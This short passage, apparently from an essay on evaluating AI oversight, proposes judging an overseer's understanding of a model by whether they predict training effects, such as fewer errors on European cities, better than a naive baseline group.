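An overseer could understand the original model and still fail this test because they know little about the effects of training. They could also pass without understanding the model, since anyone might guess that a model trained on European latitudes will make fewer mistakes about European cities. Researchers should therefore ask people who have never seen the model to make the same predictions from the same description of the training, and credit the overseer only to the extent that they predict better than this group.
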